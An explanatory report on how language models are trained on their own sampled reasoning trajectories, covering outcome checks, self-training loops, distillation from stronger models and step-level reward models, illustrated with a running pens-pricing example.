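# Learning to reason: training language models on simulated reasoning trajectories labelled with preferences

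## What is a reasoning trajectory, and why train a model on one?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It can write out its working before it answers a problem in mathematics or logic. Researchers call the written solution, from the first line of working to the answer, a reasoning trajectory. A model given the same problem twice will usually write two different trajectories, and one may be right and the other wrong.

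Developers can use that variation when the model answers a question, by having it write many solutions and picking one. They can also use it during training, by having the model write many solutions, marking them as better or worse, and adjusting the model to produce the better kind more often on its first attempt. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first models to succeed with large-scale training on checked answers were OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

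### How a model writes a solution

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. To write a solution, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes temperature, the usual control on this randomness. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so less likely tokens are drawn more often and the solutions differ more from one another.

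Suppose the problem is to find the cost of 12 pens when 3 pens cost 2 pounds. If the first token drawn is "12", the solution may go on to divide 12 by 3, find 4 packs, and multiply by 2 pounds to get 8. If the first token is "Each", the solution may well continue that each pen costs 2 pounds, which leads to the wrong answer, 24. The procedure never erases a token, so a solution that starts badly can recover only by adding more text.

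Written working also changes what the model can compute. Most current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and pass through them once for each new token. If the model has to answer at once, it has very few passes in which to complete a calculation where each stage depends on the one before. When the model writes the stages down, each result becomes part of the text and the next pass can use it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", a memory that carries over from one pass to the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without working, the network's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence, and that writing T tokens raises that number to T.

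Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured how written working affects the accuracy of three models. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with room for little more than the answer (32 tokens on most tests) and once with up to 2,048 tokens for working. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 23.1% correct to 91.1%. On the harder competition problems of MATH, it rose from 16.8% to 84.3%. It gained under five points on MMLU, which mostly tests factual knowledge, and nothing on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. On a programming test it lost 28.7 points, while a larger model of the same family gained 23.2. So the benefit is large where a problem has a long chain of dependent calculations, and small or uncertain elsewhere. The theory explains this pattern only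 loosely, because the formal limit that motivated Kurtulush's experiment applies to prompts far longer than any that could physically exist.

The content of the working matters as well as its length. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model would write useful steps if its prompt contained a few worked examples; eight were enough for school arithmetic. In another test, models wrote a row of dots in place of the working, which gave them the extra tokens without the reasoning, and their accuracy was about the same as with no working. Putting the working after the answer did not help either.

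In those experiments, only models of around 100 billion parameters gained from worked examples; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Kurtulush's 68-point gain on GSM8K came from a model less than a tenth that size. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a model can use written steps well, which leaves considerable room for training to help.

### Trajectories, steps, policies and outcome checks

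A trajectory consists of steps, each of which is one unit of the solution, such as a line of working or a single deduction. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convenience. Xiao and Zhu treat each sentence of a shopping problem as a step, while *ThoughtFold* (2026) uses simple rules, such as splitting the text at blank lines. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the choice usually depends on how finely the trainers want to give feedback. A step can be as small as a single token or as large as the entire response.

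The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), where it means a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the question plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. The model gives each token a probability, and the probability of a whole trajectory is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over all the solutions it might write. Training a policy means moving some of that probability from one solution to another.

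Trainers need to judge the quality of a solution to know which way to adjust the model. The easiest method is an outcome check, an automatic test of the final answer. Lambert uses the example of summing the primes below 20. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a short program extracts the number and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. In the simplest arrangement, a solution that passes earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, and the check ignores everything written before the answer.

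The pens problem shows what this leaves out. Imagine that a model samples eight trajectories for it, as follows.

| Trajectory | Steps | Answer in pounds | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | pass |
| Lucky | 12 − 3 = 9; 9 − 1 = 8 | 8 | pass |
| Rounding | 2 ÷ 3 is about 0.70 a pen; 12 × 0.70 = 8.40 | 8.40 | fail |
| Adding | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | fail |
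| Unfinished | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so the pens cost 4 | 4 | fail |
| Single price | each pen costs 2; 12 × 2 = 24 | 24 | fail |
| Inverted | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.50 a pen; 12 × 1.50 = 18 | 18 | fail |
| Tripling | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 | fail |

Two of the eight trajectories pass the check and get the same mark. The sound one would work for any number of packs, but the lucky one subtracts 3 and then 1 for no reason and would fail on 15 pens. The rounding and tripling trajectories both get zero, even though the rounding trajectory uses the right method with one careless approximation and the tripling trajectory has no real method.

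A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or a wrong answer through reasoning that is nearly right. Xiao and Zhu describe a faulty solution to 2x + 4 = 10 that halves 10 to get 5, then subtracts 2 to get the correct answer, 3. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions to GSM8K problems by one of their models and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were right except for a minor mistake. These samples are small and come from an old model. Lucky answers should be more common on multiple-choice tests, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

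### Searching at question time, or training beforehand

With eight trajectories in hand, there are two things to do with them, and Ke and colleagues build their survey around the difference.

Inference-time search selects among the trajectories without changing the model. One common method is a majority vote over the final answers, based on the observation that correct solutions tend to agree more often than incorrect ones. Here 8 pounds gets two votes and each of the other answers gets one, so the lucky trajectory's vote decides the result. Another method is to have a second model score each solution and return the highest-scoring one. Either method gives the customer an answer and discards the other trajectories. If the next customer asks about 15 pens, the model samples new trajectories with the same tendencies as before, including mistaking the price of a pack for the price of a pen.

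In learning to reason, the survey's name for the other regime, the same eight trajectories become training data. The bad ones are useful too, because they show which solutions the model should become less likely to produce. Ke and colleagues give the example of a branching search, where the tree of partial solutions explored to find one answer can also supply labelled training examples. Most of the computation then happens before anyone asks a question, though the trained model still has to write out its solution, which may be long.

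Another advantage of training over search is that trainers can choose problems whose answers they already know. When a customer asks a new question, no known answer is available, so a search must rely on votes or on a judge that may be wrong. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, gave this as a reason to explore during training rather than when answering a question. They also objected to the delay caused by assessing every intermediate state during a search.

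A developer can train a model on labelled trajectories and still have it generate several solutions to a hard question, then choose the answer by vote.

### Why the model writes its own examples

People are the obvious source of good trajectories, but their work is expensive. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that large sets of high-quality worked solutions are much more costly to make than plain pairs of questions and answers. Ke and colleagues call human-annotated trajectories "prohibitively expensive", and Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, use the same adjective, though neither survey gives a figure. Worked solutions cost more because someone competent has to write every line, whereas an answer key needs only one entry per problem. Marked solutions also need someone to judge every line. For advanced mathematics or programming, the people doing this work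 have to be experts.

Human-written solutions have drawbacks besides their cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that a model trained to replicate them can do no better than the people who wrote them, and may miss good approaches that no person would take. A textbook solution to the pens problem also shows only the correct method, not the particular mistakes this model makes, so it cannot teach the model to avoid them.

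People still supply most of the problems and the known answers. DeepSeek's first experimental model, R1-Zero, learned from automatic checks alone, and its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, the company added several thousand examples in a more conversational, human style. A small number of carefully chosen examples can evidently help, but supplying them becomes difficult when training needs hundreds of thousands.

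The model writes the trajectories itself, and in this sense Ke and colleagues describe collecting them as a form of simulation. The model answers a question that no customer has asked, and the outcome check shows how the attempt would have turned out. Jiao and colleagues speak of "offline simulation". They take a partly finished solution, have the model complete it several times, and count how many completions reach the correct answer. This is like a chess player trying out a line of play before a match. When a language model works without outside tools, it produces both the step and the situation that follows, and only the answer key comes from outside. There is no simulated world or simulated human thinker. The simulation is therefore only as varied as the model's own attempts. If all eight trajectories had treated 2 pounds as the price of one pen, they would all have failed the check,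 and the trainers would have had no better solution to prefer.

### Three ways to train on trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given trajectories token by token. Trainers normally keep only the solutions that pass the check, so the model would learn to imitate both the sound trajectory and the lucky one from the pens problem. It would learn nothing directly from the six failures.

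In preference learning, trainers pair two trajectories for the same problem, label one as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjust the model to raise the chosen one's probability relative to the rejected one's. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), can work entirely from a stored collection of pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new trajectories in each round, the trajectories are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely before the next round. When the score comes from an outcome check, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, with 16 attempts at each question, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By mid-2026, most reasoning models relied on RLVR, according to *ThoughtFold*.

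All three depend on the supply of trajectories, so the report begins with where they come from and how much a model can learn by copying the good ones. It then covers how to label one trajectory as better than another, and how a preference between the two changes the model. The next topics are the evidence on whether the training improves reasoning, what the model learns from the labels, and whether reinforcement learning on fresh attempts makes stored pairs unnecessary. The report then covers how much computation the training saves when the model is in use, and whether it adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable. It ends with the problem in the second row of the table, a trajectory that gets full marks despite bad reasoning.

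## Where do the trajectories come from, and what does copying the good ones achieve?

Trainers first need problems, each with a known answer or a set of test cases for the outcome check. Exams, competitions and web forums supply many of them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) remark in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that a well-educated student can solve hundreds of school word problems in a day but would struggle to invent many varied and instructive ones. When they had a model write new questions, the extra data brought little or no improvement.

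Later projects had more success. Ke and colleagues describe several methods, most of which use a strong model to rewrite existing problems or make them harder. One method turns a known quantity into the unknown. The pens problem becomes "3 pens cost 2 pounds; how many pens can you buy for 8 pounds?", and the trainers already know the answer is 12. Rewriting gives more problems but not necessarily more kinds of problem. To widen the range, some groups have a model draw up a structured map of topics, then generate questions for each part.

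Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested how much the choice of problems matters. They took 21 sources of mathematics questions, drew 31,600 questions from each, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The best set of machine-written questions led to an average of 58.8% on mathematics tests, the best human-written set to 58.5%, and another source to 38.6%. So the choice of source can change the average score by 20 points, but it makes little difference whether a person wrote the questions. Using only the best one or two sources also worked better than mixing eight or sixteen.

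### Sampling solutions, and why difficulty matters

The simplest way to collect trajectories is to sample several from the policy for each problem and run the outcome check on each. Keeping only those that pass is called rejection sampling. How many pass depends on how hard the problem is for the model.

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the trainers draw K independent trajectories. On average, Kp are right. All K are right with probability pᴷ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of getting at least one of each is 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. For eight samples, the numbers are as follows.

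| Success rate p | Right trajectories, on average | Chance of at least one right | Chance of both a right and a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 6 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 7.2 | almost 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.98 | 7.84 | almost 1 | 0.15 |

The pens problem, with two passes in eight, is near the 0.25 row. A trainer who only wants solutions to copy needs one correct trajectory, so easy problems look very productive. But comparing good solutions with bad ones requires both kinds, so a problem the model nearly always solves is as useless for that purpose as one it nearly always fails.

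Drawing more samples helps with hard problems. At a success rate of 0.02, going from 8 samples to 64 raises the chance of a mixed set from 0.15 to 0.73, but takes eight times the computation. The useful problems also change during training. The model may solve a problem a quarter of the time before a round of training and almost every time after it, so trainers have to measure difficulty again with the new policy.

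### Getting solutions to problems the model cannot solve

If the model fails every time, trainers can give it the answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this rationalisation. The trainers put the correct answer in the prompt and have the model write a solution that leads to it, which is often easier than finding a solution without the answer. They then delete the answer from the stored prompt, so that the model trains on the solution as though it had found it unaided.

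A model given a hint may write anything that ends in the right number, like the lucky trajectory in the pens problem. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried hints in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data* and found a substantial increase in solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. They left hints out of their method.

Another approach keeps the mistakes. Qin and colleagues (2024), whose work Ke and colleagues summarise, took the trees of partial solutions produced by a branching search and flattened each into a single text that included some failed branches. A language model wrote sentences to join each of these branches to the successful path. A flattened record for the pens problem might read: "Each pen costs 2 pounds, so 12 pens cost 24. But 2 pounds is the price of three pens, so that is too much. There are 4 packs, which cost 8 pounds." Unlike a clean solution,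 this text shows the model how to recover from a bad start. However, ordinary supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the whole text, so it also makes the opening mistake more likely.

The last source is a stronger model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and the model that supplies the output is the teacher. A good teacher can solve problems that the student cannot, and its long solutions often include checks and changes of direction, so there is no need to assemble such solutions from a search tree. Distillation requires a better model whose full reasoning is visible. Guha and colleagues trace its spread to models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which showed users their long reasoning.

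### What supervised fine-tuning does with a trajectory

Supervised fine-tuning treats each accepted trajectory as a text to predict. Let x be the problem, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the stored solution, and π_θ the policy, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training changes θ to reduce this loss:

L_SFT(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

E is the average over all stored pairs of problem and solution, and the sum runs over every token in a solution. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. Reducing the sum makes the whole trajectory more likely. Singh and colleagues apply the loss only to the solution, because the model doesn't need to learn to write the problem.

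The formula has no term for whether a step is correct or how the trajectory compares with others. Trainers make all the judgements earlier, when they decide what goes into the dataset.

### Self-training from 2022 to 2023

If a model trains on its own correct solutions, it should then solve more problems, which gives it more solutions to train on. Zelikman and colleagues built STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) around this loop:

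1. Put a few worked examples in the prompt (ten, for instance) and have the model attempt each training problem once.
2. Keep the trajectories whose answers match the key.
3. Give the model the answers to the problems it failed, have it try again, and keep the trajectories that now reach the right answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

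Step 4 starts from the original model every time to limit overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues applied STaR to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after training to give the answer alone. With STaR it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, its score rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%.

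The hints helped more with arithmetic than with GSM8K. Before training, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After one round with hints, it got 32%. Without hints, it had to learn sums of one length before it made much progress on the next. On GSM8K, hints added just 0.5% of the training problems to the dataset and 0.6 points to the score. The loop ended with accepted solutions for 28.7% of those problems, so the model had nothing to learn from on the rest.

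STaR made only one ordinary attempt at each problem, choosing the most probable token at every position. Zelikman and colleagues had tried sampling more randomly to get extra solutions, but found that this produced more correct answers reached by bad reasoning and led to worse models.

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to every training question. A program rejected solutions with a wrong answer or a false calculation, and kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. The researchers added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the original LLaMA models on the combined set. They called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

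The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. It averaged 53.3 correct solutions per question, but only 5.25 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct solutions, only 2.78 of which were distinct, and its score did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Keeping the duplicates gave results similar to removing them. The benefit evidently came from training on different ways to solve a problem, and the larger model produced too few. When the researchers pooled solutions from several models, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3%.

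Singh and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, applied the loop to larger models and harder problems. Their method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems. It kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. The larger of two PaLM 2 models gained 6.34 points on MATH and the smaller gained 5.94, so the benefit did not shrink with model size in this case.

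Repeating the loop helped in mathematics. Three rounds took the larger model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds made the model worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the programming set had about a third as many problems.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the model's own solutions were better training material than human ones. They took about 5,000 problems and trained one copy of the model on one human solution per problem and another copy on one model-written solution per problem. The model-written solutions gave better results. They suggest this is because those solutions were closer to what the model would write anyway. But the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own, so closeness cannot be all that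 matters. The larger model had solved more of the training problems, which probably explains the difference.

The scores are now of historical interest, since the small Qwen model in Kurtulush's experiment scored far higher on GSM8K. Sampling, checking and fine-tuning are still standard parts of training.

### Why the loop should work: expectation-maximisation

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here, trainers know the problem and want a correct result, but the trajectory that should connect them is hidden.

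Let O = 1 mean that the attempt succeeds. The policy's chance of success on problem x is the sum, over all possible trajectories y, of π_θ(y | x) times the probability that y succeeds. Nobody can add up all possible trajectories, so the method introduces a second distribution over them, q, and works with a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of the chance of success:

log P(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[ log P(O = 1 | x, y) ] − KL(q ‖ π_θ)

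The first term on the right is high when q gives high probability to successful trajectories. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the policy. The method raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

The expectation step holds the policy fixed and finds the best q, which is proportional to π_θ(y | x) times the probability that y succeeds. With a pass-or-fail check, q is the current policy restricted to trajectories that pass. Trainers approximate it by sampling trajectories from the policy and discarding those that fail. In the pens problem, q would put all its weight on the sound trajectories and the lucky ones.

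The maximisation step holds q fixed and moves the policy towards it by maximising the average of log π_θ(y | x) over the trajectories in q. This is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted solutions.

If trainers could carry out both steps exactly, the right-hand side would never fall from one round to the next. In practice, they use a small sample and the training is imperfect. The guarantee also does not cover new problems, as the programming results show.

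The theory clarifies the choice of how to weight problems. In the exact version, q sums to 1 for each problem, so hard and easy problems count equally. If trainers pool the accepted samples, a problem the model solves 30 times out of 32 has thirty times the influence of one it solves once. The cap of ten solutions per problem reduces that ratio to ten to one.

### Copying long solutions from stronger models

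Since 2025, much of the work on supervised training has used long trajectories from models that already reason well. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual dataset as triples of a question, its answer, and a reasoning trace written by a stronger model. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026), Yu, Guo and colleagues call this kind of training a crucial foundation for reasoning ability.

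In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest dataset that would work. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model solve each one. Removing technical failures and badly formatted questions left 51,581, and dropping every question that either of two Qwen models could answer left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions.

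In self-training, the student writes its own examples, so a problem it always fails is useless. Muennighoff and colleagues considered such problems the best kind to include when a teacher could solve them.

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when, during the test, the software added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to stop reasoning and made it continue. They compared the model with other 32-billion-parameter models that had learned from a teacher.

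| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7% |
| s1, without "Wait" | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples but scored 20 points apart, which suggests that the teacher and the choice of problems matter as much as the number of examples. The model trained on the largest dataset still scored highest.

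In the s1 project, a model trained on all 59,000 examples scored 53.3%, solving one more problem than a model trained on the selected 1,000, but its training took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. A model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training, and that the examples only activated it. This view fits a result reported by Ke and colleagues, in which Ye and colleagues (2025) had similar success with 817 examples on Qwen2.5-32B, but not on the weaker Qwen1.5-32B.

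Smaller models seem to need much more data. Guha and colleagues trained four generations of 7-billion-parameter models on successively larger datasets. The model scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with a million, and 69.0% with 1.2 million. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better when trained on their final dataset than on s1's revised examples. The generations differed in more than dataset size, and the last gain, which was large for so few extra examples, probably came more from better choices of questions and teacher. Ke and colleagues cite separate work by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which accuracy kept rising with up to a million examples, but by less and less.

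To make those choices, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. They found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower on the tests. Taking 16 solutions to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. None of the methods they tried for filtering out bad answers made a significant difference.

That last result has support from s1, although it seems to conflict with the idea of rejection sampling. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of s1's 1,000 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. A likely explanation is that a strong teacher's failed attempts at hard problems still contain many good steps, which is often not true of a weak model's failed attempts at easy ones. Filtering also removes hard problems more often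 than easy ones, which may cancel out some of its benefit. Neither project tested these explanations directly.

The teacher models that write the traces change quickly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1.1 models were trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, and that the share of solutions the grader judged correct rose to 63.0%. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) describes a small recent example, a question-answering system for education. Its developers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write a new reasoning trace for every training item. They had too few open-ended questions, so they also had the teacher write some and kept only those whose answers the logic solver Z3 could confirm.

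### How Olmo 3's developers built their supervised data

Most companies do not publish the training data for their reasoning models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains how the institute assembled about 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter version of its model.

The largest part is 752,997 mathematics examples based on the OpenThoughts questions. Each question appears up to 16 times with different solutions, so there are probably around 47,000 distinct questions. Some of the original solutions had reached a 16,000-token limit before giving an answer. Ettinger and colleagues had QwQ-32B write these again with a 32,000-token limit and discarded any that were still unfinished.

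QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem in one large programming set. GPT-4.1 wrote test cases, and only programs that passed went into the dataset. This produced 466,677 examples. Prompts with precise requirements, such as a particular format, went through a similar process, with a program to check each requirement. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses for general conversation and safety.

The developers did much of the filtering for reasons other than correctness. They removed examples that had unclear licences, repeated themselves excessively, or overlapped with test questions. They also removed examples that mentioned other companies' models, because a student model would copy its teacher's statements about who made it.

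To decide on the mixture, they trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples and then added as many as 100,000 from one category at a time. Examples with precise requirements raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7% to 70.4%, but lowered one programming score from 35.4% to 25.0%. Every category helped on at least one test, so the final mixture includes some of each.

After this stage alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% on AIME 2024. By then it had little left to gain from copying, since the results got worse when Ettinger and colleagues continued training on solutions from another strong model, Qwen3 32B.

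### What imitation leaves unused

Supervised fine-tuning discards failures. Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each question, of which nearly 47 were discarded. Zelikman and colleagues' comparison of their loop with reinforcement learning shows how the information in failures is lost. To raise the expected reward, training adjusts the model in proportion to the reward times the gradient of log π_θ(y | x), the direction that makes trajectory y more likely. A wrong answer's reward is 0, so its trajectory contributes nothing to the update. Failures still become less likely as successes become more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but nothing directs that reduction at the mistakes the model actually makes.

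Self-training also concentrates on problems the model can already solve. Singh and colleagues limit this imbalance by capping the number of solutions per problem, and Ke and colleagues describe work by Tong and colleagues (2024) that collects more successful solutions to harder questions. Neither remedy helps with a problem that has no accepted solution, which was the case for about 2,500 of the 7,500 MATH problems with Singh and colleagues' method.

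Every token in an accepted trajectory has the same weight in the loss. Ke and colleagues observe that many tokens in a long solution only help the text to flow, and that few contribute directly to the reasoning. Per token, "so let us see" counts as much as the step that solves the problem. In the lucky solution to the pens problem, training reinforces the unjustified subtraction as strongly as the final answer.

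Comparing trajectories could show which steps matter. The sound, adding and unfinished solutions to the pens problem all start by dividing 12 by 3 to get 4 packs. The sound one then multiplies by 2, the adding one adds 2, and the unfinished one stops. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the sound solution, so it treats the division and the multiplication alike, although only the multiplication distinguishes that solution from the two failures.

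## How is one trajectory judged better than another?

Trainers must label the solution that multiplies 4 by 2 as better than the one that adds 2 before they can learn from the difference. The cheapest way to label trajectories is the outcome check, in which a program compares each final answer with an answer key. It can mark a million trajectories at almost no cost.

It also passes solutions like the lucky one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that reached the correct answer. A substantial share contained faulty working, and the share grew as the problems got harder. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), however, argues that wrong working usually leads to a wrong answer in mathematics, more so than in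 other fields. Both can be true, since the 2022 paper used short school problems and Zhang and colleagues went up to olympiad level.

A failed check also doesn't show where the solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed adds little information.

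### People marking steps

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to mark the steps instead. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH competition problems with one step per line. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

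For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. One reason for this convention, given in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), is that it is no longer clear what a "correct" step means after a mistake. In the pens problem, "12 × 2 = 24" is correct arithmetic, but it relies on the false claim that each pen costs 2 pounds. Under these rules, the adding solution gets a positive mark and then a negative one. The lucky solution fails at its first subtraction, so human marks distinguish it from the sound solution, which the outcome check could not do.

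The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid wasting the labellers' time on obvious errors, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but were rated highly by the best scoring model so far. They could not afford to repeat the collection without this selection, so they tested the selection's effect on smaller models, with a large model in place of the human labellers. Matching the results from the selected solutions took about 2.6 times as many random ones.

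People make mistakes too, and Ke and colleagues note that judging the quality of reasoning is hard even for humans. Lightman and colleagues required their labellers to agree with them at least 75% of the time on a screening test. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers from this that up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because 75% was the pass mark rather than the average, and Lightman and colleagues later removed labellers whose work got worse.

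"Let's Verify Step by Step" used correctness labels on individual steps to train a process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. It compared the PRM with an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether each solution's final answer is correct. A generator wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, more than the outcome model or a majority vote. On 234 recent exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

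The two models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, again using the large PRM as the labeller. Step labels did better at every dataset size. Outcome labels worked better when the large PRM supplied them, passing a solution only if every step looked right, than when they came from checking the final answer. Some of the weakness of answer checking therefore comes from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* had found similar final accuracy with step and outcome labels, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of step labelling in that work.

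### Estimating the value of a step from rollouts

Jiao and colleagues get step labels without human markers, through their offline simulation: they count how many of K completions, or rollouts, from a given step reach the known answer. Let τ_t be the trajectory up to step t, y the known answer, and τ⁽ᵏ⁾ the k-th completed version. Then

r_f(τ⁽ᵏ⁾, y) = 1 if τ⁽ᵏ⁾ reaches y, and 0 otherwise

r_e(τ_t, y) = Σₖ r_f(τ⁽ᵏ⁾, y), for k from 1 to K

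Dividing the count r_e by K gives an estimate of the step value, the chance of reaching the right answer from that point.

Here are some invented counts for the pens problem, with five rollouts from each step.

| Trajectory | First step | Successes | Second step | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs | 3 of 5 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Adding | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs | 3 of 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 of 5 |
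| Lucky | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 of 5 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Single price | each pen costs 2 | 2 of 5 | 12 × 2 = 24 | 1 of 5 |

The division's estimated value is 3/5, or 0.6. With only five rollouts, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), about 0.22, so the true value could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023) developed a very similar method at the same time in *Math-Shepherd*. They call the fraction of rollouts that succeed the soft estimate. They also define a hard estimate, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. In the table, the addition gets a hard estimate of 0 and every other step gets 1, including the claim that each pen costs 2 pounds.

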